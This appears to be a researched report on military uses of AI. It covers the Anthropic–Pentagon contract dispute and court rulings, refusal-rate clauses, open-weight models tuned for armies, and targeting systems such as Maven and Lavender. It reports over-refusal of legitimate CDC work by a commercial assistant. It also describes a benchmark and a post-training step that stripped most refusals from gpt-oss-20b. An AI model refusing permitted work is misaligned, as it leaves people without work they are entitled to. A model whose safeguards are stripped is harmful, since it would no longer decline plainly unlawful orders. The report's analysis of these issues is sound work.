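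There also seems to be little evidence of actual refusals. In California the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Staff there were using the ordinary commercial Claude, which declined some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had built partly to refuse less.

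Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between the secretary's terms and the label. The 2018 Act requires the secretary to determine first that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer cutting ties completely to the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. If that is enough, the requirement is a weak safeguard, and any supplier that insists on its own limits now has to allow for the risk of exclusion.

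The two courts disagree on free speech. Katsas argues mainly from a timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he rejected the clause. Lin noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. The dates fit both accounts, since Amodei rejected the clause and criticised the government's position in the same public statement. Henderson did not address the question, because she thought the statute settled the case.

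The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the order for contractors to cut all ties.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of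 Catholic theologians have urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

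### OpenAI's limits and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

OpenAI signed its classified-network amendment on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said it had secured red lines against autonomous killing and spying on Americans. The Intercept objects that the deal, as drafted, still permits whatever the government considers legal. Both descriptions can be accurate if the red lines prohibit only what the law already forbids, but then they would not prevent lawful uses that are unwise.

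OpenAI relies more on its models' trained refusals and its cloud filters. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral critic. OpenAI's position is stronger in one respect because, by its own account, it kept some technical control. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

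The model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines for safety or policy reasons, therefore matters. If the contract allows every lawful use, refusals are much of what can still stop the model from answering a request. The Pentagon evidently knew this, since the disputed version of the agreement, P00003, contains the "minimal refusal rates" clause.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI agreed to this wording. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document that both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the clause was the final one.

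Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said more narrowly that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. A Pentagon aide, Trevor Tiedeman, promised to explain fully how the wrong file had got through several rounds of checking, then stopped replying.

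OpenAI's denial seems more likely to be true than false, because officials sometimes mix up drafts and OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by flatly denying something it had signed. Releasing the final text would settle the matter. Either way, OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The Pentagon's meaning is less certain. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an air force planning lawful strikes would want that refusal removed. Khlaaf took "minimal" to mean few safeguards or none. The draft did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing, or how rare refusals had to be. An "all lawful uses" term is limited by the law, but under a target for minimal refusals, refusing an unlawful order would count as a failure like any other. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders,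 and a model trained only to refuse as seldom as possible would have no equivalent duty.

### What Memorandum 11 requires of suppliers

In June 2026 the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which addressed the Pentagon's fear of remote interference with a general rule that no vendor may be able to disable or alter a system already in use unless the government approves. The government may also end a contract over a pattern of contrary conduct, so one disputed incident would presumably not be enough.

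The first rule would have made little difference to Anthropic. According to Lin's ruling, the company already could not disable or alter a deployed Claude, and the Pentagon had to test and approve any new version before Anthropic could introduce it. The rule seems to be more of a problem for OpenAI, which says it can update the filters around its models. If a filter is part of the fielded system, OpenAI would need permission to tighten it, even after finding that people were misusing the model.

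The rule also does not cover refusals already in the model at delivery. If a model declines one request in fifty when it is delivered, the supplier needs approval to raise that rate later, but the rule does not require the supplier to lower it. To get a lower rate, the Pentagon has to negotiate over training, as it apparently tried to do with OpenAI, or choose a model that refuses less.

The memorandum also defines "controllability" and "steerability". Steerability bears more directly on a system's goals, since it means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An official could ask for it just to make an assistant follow military instructions and formats. But the objectives need not come from a user's request, so a buyer who wanted a system to pursue a fixed aim could also ask for steerability. The definition describes an ability the government wants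 and doesn't commit anyone to a particular training objective.

The fight with Anthropic was about permissions. Hegseth praised Claude and wanted more of it, and he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the same service without the two restrictions. The "minimal refusal rates" clause would have affected training, but even that pointed towards an assistant that does what its user asks more often. Anthropic's two limits were only in the contract, so the Pentagon would have had the same model on February 28 if Amodei had signed.

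## What changes when an open-weight model is tuned for military use?

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over doesn't arise when an army uses one, because a licence replaces the contract and the developer can't update, monitor or switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The model initially keeps the refusals the developer trained into it, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to remove them.

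### Why armed forces want their own copy

Commercial assistants mostly run in large data centres. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, point out that an enemy can destroy the data centre or cut the network between it and the soldier, and that security rules keep classified material off public networks. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a start-up founded by military veterans that sells models small enough to run on a laptop without a network connection. The company is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). A submarine is probably the clearest case for the product, since a crew hiding underwater can't send questions to a data centre.

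Owning a copy of the model also makes a buyer less dependent on its supplier. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude, whereas a developer cannot take back a model that the Army has already downloaded.

NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements on classified networks, make open models. To Vima reports that NVIDIA's agreement covers its Nemotron series. Palantir is also bringing Nemotron models into air-gapped government systems, which have no link to outside networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises customers' control over the model's parameters and their own data. The US military and its contractors had shown interest in OpenAI's open-weight models by November 2025, according to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

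In its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI ruled out installing its models on hardware in the field or supplying them without safety training. Those limits may hold for its strongest models, but they don't cover its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and alter under the Apache 2.0 licence, as VentureBeat explained when they came out. EdgeRunner adapted the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, to run on soldiers' own devices and later removed most of its refusals.

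### Teaching a model the subject

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, describe military tuning in unusual detail. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, paid for 96% of the work and employs some of the authors. They began with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small Chinese model fresh from pretraining, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the text of US military manuals and other public defence documents, about 107 million words and pieces of words.
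2. It practised on 255,000 questions and answers that other models had written from such documents and from ten years of defence news.
3. It learned to prefer the better of two answers. In about 19,000 of the pairs, the worse answer had a deliberate flaw, such as an overgeneralisation or a confusion between military terms.

On the team's multiple-choice test, the first stage raised the score from 72.0% to 78.5%, the second to 85.1% and the third to 86.0%. GPT-5 scored 92.2% with no tuning by the team. On open-ended questions, which another model marked out of 100, the tuned model scored 64.5 and GPT-5 scored 72.3. The real gap may be wider, because the team used the same software to produce the test and practice questions.

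Defence questions made up about a fifth of the examples in the main round of the second training stage, and about one in fifteen of the pairs in the third. The rest taught the model to follow instructions and answer well in general. This bears on the economic objection to Bostrom's thesis. Qwen3-8B-Base was not yet an assistant, so the team could have trained it towards a very different goal, but with a defence company paying, they used most of their examples to make it an assistant.

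EdgeRunner started with a finished assistant, gpt-oss-20b, and tuned it on 1.6 million questions and answers that language models had written from military documents and websites. It then compared the result, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5 on four tests covering combat arms (mainly infantry), battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Each model took each test at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

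FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity, which is too strong. A tie here only means that the test failed to separate the models, and the cyber test had just 142 questions. At the medium setting EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors on it than GPT-5, yet that counts as a tie because the margin of uncertainty was even larger. The company also publishes only relative scores:

relative error = (EdgeRunner's error rate − GPT-5's error rate) / GPT-5's error rate

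On general military knowledge at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 5.4% lower than GPT-5's in relative terms. That could mean it got about 18.9% of the questions wrong to GPT-5's 20%, or about 56.8% to GPT-5's 60%, and at the higher rates neither model would be much use to a soldier. The company keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, though it offers audits to service members and civil servants.

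A small model could still quite plausibly match a large one at recalling doctrine, since this depends mostly on training on the right manuals. The authors accept that small models may be worse overall, and say that theirs might be bad at imitating Elizabethan prose, for example.

### From Army documents to Army conversations

The US Army began prototyping its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in 2024. Thousands of people use it every day to get answers that draw on Army doctrine and training materials, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In the US Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, says his team hosted open language models from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral without training any. He wanted an Army-specific model because it would handle the Army's acronyms better and base its recommendations on Army doctrine.

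In August 2026, EdgeRunner and the Army's AI Integration Center announced such a model, EdgeRunner-Camo. The developers tuned it on Army data that included records from CamoGPT. 蕃新聞's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites The Defense Post, puts the CamoGPT records at 1.4 million conversations. The developers filtered out personal details, questions unrelated to military matters, and questions that a model could answer only by looking something up. EdgeRunner says the tuning cut errors by up to 37% on six new Army benchmarks, presumably meaning 37% on the best of the six. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reprints the company's account.

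Those conversations are better evidence of what soldiers want from AI than any manual. The Pentagon has ruled out training on what its staff type into ChatGPT Mil, so the Army is learning from users of an open model in a way that it isn't from users of ChatGPT Mil.

Much of what EdgeRunner sells is for office work. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* (2026), published in April, announces a six-month contract to help with purchasing. The company's agent, WarClaw, interprets intelligence reports but also drafts briefings and works with PowerPoint and Outlook. Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026), a Polish report from June, describes EdgeRunner's AI as having gained access to classified US military data, which does not necessarily mean that it has been trained on that data.

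### Knowing the answer and giving it

A model can refuse to tell a patrol what the manual says about roadside bombs, even when it has that information. EdgeRunner's staff tested how often this happens (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*). US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for the test without help from AI. The lead question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, fairly common and likely to make a model refuse. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own.

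To score each reply, software first searched it for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. The researchers had tried using only the second model, but it often marked full answers as refusals, typically because the unsafe content had triggered its own safety training. The final method wrongly counts an evasive reply as an answer if the reply contains none of the listed phrases.

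| Model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Deflected or blank (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b after military tuning) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| EdgeRunner 20B after a further step to remove refusals | 69.5 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
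| EdgeRunner Medium (a tuned Mistral model) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek R1 answered more than any other public model and GPT-5 Nano answered the least. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about eleven times as many of these questions as GPT-5.2, which is surprising because the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained" models in a case about Anthropic. These were the public versions, and Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil may behave quite differently. Settings also matter, since one version of xAI's Grok answered 58.1% of the questions with reasoning off and 16.6% with it on.

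These figures don't show how often models refuse ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that models would probably refuse. The highest refusal rate on those questions was 98.2%, from one small Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite. Defense One overgeneralized from this when it reported that the best-known models reject military commands about 98% of the time. EdgeRunner, whose founder co-wrote the paper, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells military models as the remedy. Developers have since released newer models, which may refuse more or less often.

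EdgeRunner 20B is a version of gpt-oss-20b tuned on 1.6 million military questions and answers. The tuning improved the model's knowledge but barely reduced its refusals of the veterans' questions, from 97.0% to 96.7%. The researchers then made a separate change aimed only at the refusals. It raised the share of questions answered from 3.0% to 69.5% and lowered scores on the company's other military tests by a relative 2% on average, so a score of 80 would fall to 78.4.

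The separation has limits. When the researchers raised the share of questions the model answered to 93%, the average loss on military tests rose to 14%, which would take a score of 80 below 69. The losses were also uneven. In a version that answered about 80% of the questions, scores fell by 16% on one test, apparently about the C-130 transport aircraft, but hardly moved on one of the battlefield-medicine tests. The researchers found no major pattern in the new mistakes, and the model reasoned at the same length as before, so an officer would have trouble guessing which subjects the model had become worse at.

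A buyer who dislikes refusals can also start from a different model. EdgeRunner Medium, which EdgeRunner tuned from Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7%. The researchers did not report a score for the untuned Mistral model, so it's hard to know how much of that rate came from the tuning.

FitzGerald and colleagues regard removing refusals from an already trained model as a stopgap. They argue that developers of closed military models should redo all of post-training without examples that teach the model to refuse military questions, and aim for zero refusals. They would keep many other safety behaviours and drop only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. The common safety categories they mention include harassment, sexual material and the exposure of personal information.

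Their benchmark is a poor guide for drawing that line. Every question in it is legitimate, so a model that would answer anything, lawful or not, could get full marks. The Pentagon's disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates" has the same fault. A better test would also give the model credit for declining some requests, such as those for help with plainly unlawful orders. It would also need to check unrelated behaviour, since narrow training can change how a model acts elsewhere.

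### Llama in two armies

Meta released its Llama models with published weights and a list of forbidden uses. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had used one of these models, Llama 2 13B, to build ChatBIT, a military tool. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Decoder reported that they tuned the model on 100,000 records of military conversations. According to The Japan Times (2024), they wanted it to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions.

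Meta's terms barred military use at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and Meta called the PLA's use unauthorised. It could do little else because it had no way to recall the PLA's copy.

Within days, on November 4, 2024, Meta loosened the rule for its own country, allowing US government agencies and their contractors to use Llama for national security. American contractors could now tune the model for military use, as the Chinese researchers had done without permission. The same day, Scale AI, an American AI company, released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had tuned for military users. The timing suggests that the two companies had agreed on the exception beforehand.

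Scale AI trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and material in line with US policy, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). It offers the model through its own secure platform, Donovan. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the model's uses as generating courses of action (the options that staff officers prepare for a commander), analysing adversaries and strategic planning. These uses are closer to decisions about fighting than the administrative work CamoGPT does, but officers still ask the questions and choose among the options.

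Licence terms therefore indicate something about a company's policy but much less about who will use its model. The Apache licence on gpt-oss has no such restrictions. International rules don't fill the gap either. According to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, global forums on AI governance have paid little attention to military uses of open models.

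### Chinese tenders and what they can prove

ChatBIT is known from a research paper, which is evidence that the researchers built something but not that any unit used it. The PLA's interest has since moved to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute, counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, probably from a wider search. The procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of what the PLA buys. Private companies won most of the contracts.

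Many of the requests are for clerical work. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Both examples come from Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which argues for restricting chip sales to China, so they may have been chosen because they are striking.

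A tender shows only what a unit hoped to buy, though, and a contractor may deliver it late, badly or never. It also does not usually show whether the contractor trained DeepSeek further. A translation tool could be the unmodified public model, running on a military server with new documents as input. According to the Reuters account that OODA Loop reproduces, Jamestown's researchers say that some pilots are under way, but the extent of deployment is a state secret. There is better public evidence of everyday use for the American systems, especially CamoGPT.

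### Grades, and the distance to the frontier

EdgeRunner's models, Defense Llama, ChatBIT and Park's model are all specialised assistants. Their developers trained them further on military material, and as far as anyone has described that training, it taught them to answer users well. Removing EdgeRunner 20B's refusals added a permission change. CamoGPT, as Doyle described it, involved only a permission change, because his team hosted other companies' assistants and did no training.

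The DeepSeek tools are harder to classify. The system for unmanned vehicles would still be an assistant if DeepSeek only turned a commander's instructions into routes, but not if the contractor trained it to win simulated missions, and the tender doesn't make clear which is planned.

None of the tuned models with published details is close to the frontier in general ability. They have between 8 and 24 billion parameters, partly so that they fit on modest hardware. On six general benchmarks in science, mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, Park and colleagues' model averaged 64.7, compared with 82.4 for GPT-5. Newer models have passed GPT-5 since its release in August 2025, so the gap is now wider. EdgeRunner's ties with GPT-5 are only on military questions, where training on the manuals can make up for a small model's weaker general ability. Such a model may be good enough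 for an assistant on a submarine, but it would be a weak starting point for planning a campaign.

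## What are targeting and combat systems trained to do?

Armed forces also use AI systems that don't converse with users. Some identify vehicles in drone footage, and others fly aircraft against an opponent. Training typically rewards an image model for choosing the right label and an air-combat agent for winning. Public evidence suggests that training still rewards a language model inside a targeting platform for giving a good answer.

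### Recognising objects and scoring people

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider programme from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which officers see its results. The programme's image models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets. When they find one, the platform draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

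The Pentagon has published little about how it trains these models, but image recognisers usually learn from pictures that people have labelled. The penalty for a mistake can take the same form as in language-model pretraining, except that the model predicts a label instead of the next word. The penalty for mislabelling a fuel truck is the same whether the label would be used for an airstrike or a traffic survey. The model is trained to label images correctly, not to fulfil a user's request, as an assistant is, or to win anything.

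Maven's models were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In bad weather or poor visibility, the figure fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then. It's unclear which mistakes the figure includes. An analyst can catch the error if the model labels a bus as a missile launcher, but may have nothing marked to check if the model misses a launcher.

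In Gaza, Israel used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and another called Lavender to recommend people. Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar habits, such as changing phones often. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

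According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then let units use the lists widely. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants even by the army's own criteria. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers. If so, the system had learned too broad a definition of a militant, and the check might not have caught it. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was male. No comparable error rate for the Gospel is public.

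The army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account of how Lavender worked seems more convincing, because a plain database would not need a score or a test of its accuracy. It is harder to judge from outside how carefully a typical officer checked the names. People chose the score above which someone became a target, so Lavender did not learn that threshold.

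### A reward for winning a dogfight

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs fought each other in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the program that came second, which Pope, Ide and colleagues built at Lockheed Martin, the aircraft maker. The program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five games to none.

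In this simulator, an aircraft loses health while it is in a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. It also loses the fight if it drops below 1,000 feet. A program that starts by flying at random would almost never line up a shot, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. The team added smaller rewards and penalties for things that make a win more or less likely, a technique called reward shaping.

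They used it to train three policies (programs that turn what the aircraft senses into control movements). One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and the other two were an aggressive and a cautious shooter. A fourth program, the selector, chose between them ten times a second. Its reward at each moment was, in simplified form,

reward = −(aim error / 180) + 5 × shot − 5 × shot taken − 4 × too low

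The aim error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. "Shot" is close to 1 when that angle is under one degree and the range is suitable, and otherwise close to 0. "Shot taken" is the same measure applied to the opponent's aim. "Too low" rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft descends past about 1,300 feet. The examples below assume that the two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart.

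| Moment in the fight | Aim | Shot | Shot taken | Too low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind the opponent, aiming at it | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| The same, but only 1,200 feet above the ground | 0 | +5 | 0 | −4 | +1 |
| Nose at right angles to the opponent, nobody aiming | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Head-on, both aiming | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind and aiming | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −6 |

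Training adjusts the selector to maximise this reward over a whole fight, plus a small bonus for varying its choices. The selector's only reward for position is for pointing at the opponent. The manoeuvring policy also gets about +1 for being directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 when the positions are reversed.

An assistant's reward, as described earlier, is roughly

reward = score(request, answer) − β × drift

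The dogfighter is the clearest published example of a combat system trained for an objective other than assisting a user. Its reward doesn't include following requests. Its inputs are quantities such as altitude, speed, fuel and the angles between the two aircraft, so a commander can't tell it to break off and escort a damaged plane. The team would have to retrain it or write separate software to override it.

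The program didn't learn quite what its makers wanted, though. In the championship match it took 7% more shots than its opponent, an agent from the company Heron Systems, but lost because it took them from further away and did less damage. At close range it tended to give up its attack to get into a better position for the next one. Pope and colleagues suspect this was because they had given each aircraft ten times its normal health in training so that fights would last longer. The program's inputs also didn't include its opponent's remaining health, so it would let a nearly beaten opponent go.

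The dogfighting program is tiny compared with language models. Each of its three flying policies has a single hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons and roughly a million parameters, and the whole program has perhaps four million parameters. Frontier companies rarely publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, has 671 billion. The longest part of the program's training took up to a month on a single rented machine with eight graphics chips.

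The dogfighting program is also extremely narrow. It can fight one opponent with one gun, and the simulator gives it that opponent's exact position. When the team moved the program to a different type of graphics chip, rounding differences in about the sixth decimal place built up until some wins became losses. The team fixed this by rounding the numbers more coarsely during training. The program is good at dogfighting but has no skills that would help it plan a campaign or understand an order.

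### From the simulator to real aircraft

The trials were a first step in a DARPA programme that went on to use the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI agents had flown it in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but never needed to during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the flight software. The flights showed that agents from this line of research could control a real aircraft at close quarters, but did little to broaden what the agents could do.

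The US Air Force is now developing drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI, one of the companies supplying software to fly them, bought Heron Systems in 2021, which directly connects the trials to the current programme. It's much less clear what these drones' software is trained to do. Some of it may be hand-written rules, which Pope and colleagues said were still the norm for deployed autopilots because people didn't trust learned ones. It's also unclear what the software is trained to do in drone swarms, in which many aircraft coordinate.

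One likely difference is how heavily a designer would penalise the loss of an aircraft. In the dogfight reward, a head-on exchange is worth 0 because the penalty for being shot equals the reward for shooting. If the aircraft were a cheap drone and the penalty were 1 instead of 5, the same exchange would be worth +4, and that single change would make training favour head-on attacks. For a swarm, the designer could go further and reward the group as a whole, so that losing three drones to expose one radar counted as a success.

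The Pentagon is creating a headquarters for such systems. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and officials were still setting deadlines to establish it two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Claude in the Iran campaign

The war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, is the best-documented case of a frontier assistant in a targeting chain. The US military used the Maven Smart System to help it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

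Maven is a chain of programs, and Claude was one of them. Image models label objects. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit a given target, using distance, fuel and time to strike. Claude handled language, and officers could ask it questions about the battlefield. A former Maven technology chief said language models can find patterns across thousands of the image models' detections. Klare adds that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

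Press accounts often do not distinguish between these roles. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The Decoder's summary of the original Washington Post report says the system suggested "hundreds of targets", while The News International's summary, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), gives 1,000 as the number struck. Later retellings may have merged the two figures. No public account shows how many of the targets Claude proposed, how many it only ranked, and how many were already on older lists.

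Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to RTÉ. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The second claim makes the first less reassuring, because an officer who reads the evidence before approving a target exercises much more judgment than one who clicks through a ranked list. There is no public record of how long officers spent on each target.

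As far as outsiders know, Claude was still trained to answer people well when it was used in the war. Each strike produces a record of the target, the weapon and the damage, and a company could in principle use such records to reward a model for damage done, which would move the model into the third grade. In the system Klare describes, damage reports were given to the model as input text for the next list, but no public source describes anyone using them to train it.

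### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence had not updated its records. AI's role in this strike has received more scrutiny than its role in any other.

The accounts disagree on how the site became a target. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, found that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say the compound would probably have come from a list Central Command had compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets.

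Later reports point mainly to human failures. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the relevant systems didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency".

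Human error therefore seems the most likely cause, but the AI may still have contributed. A model that ranks an outdated list will rank the mistakes on it too, and faster ranking gives people less time to find them. It's equally possible that Claude never handled this target, or that a language model with access to more records would have found the analyst's note. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that even the number of munitions is unknown because of the Pentagon's silence. Outsiders can't tell what Claude contributed to this strike, or to almost any other, without seeing the prompts and outputs.

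### Claude's successors and the Agent Network

By September the Pentagon said it had moved Maven's work from Claude to other suppliers. Michael's remarks about users preferring ChatGPT and finding Grok faster suggest that both models now have some role there, but the Pentagon hasn't published which model does which job. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, one expert worries that after the switch, staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

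In June 2026 the Pentagon also launched the Agent Network, a tool that relies more heavily on agents. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department stresses that the Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. Palantir and Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans, are among the main contractors.

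An officer can consult Maven when they have a question, whereas the Agent Network is meant to bring options to commanders unprompted. That makes it quite different from a chatbot, but its objective is probably the same, since the agents would still be following a standing instruction to look for certain developments and report them. The agents would influence decisions through what they leave out. A commander who sees three options may never learn about a fourth, so the ability to "select" gives them less control than it seems to.

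Experts disagree on whether such agents are reliable enough. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computing for each piece of a word it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more computing than a short answer allows. The argument is sound for short answers, but an agent can work through thousands of intermediate steps or hand the calculation to ordinary software. A Pentagon intelligence security official raises a more practical worry in the same article, saying it will be nearly impossible to govern every agent the department's staff are building.

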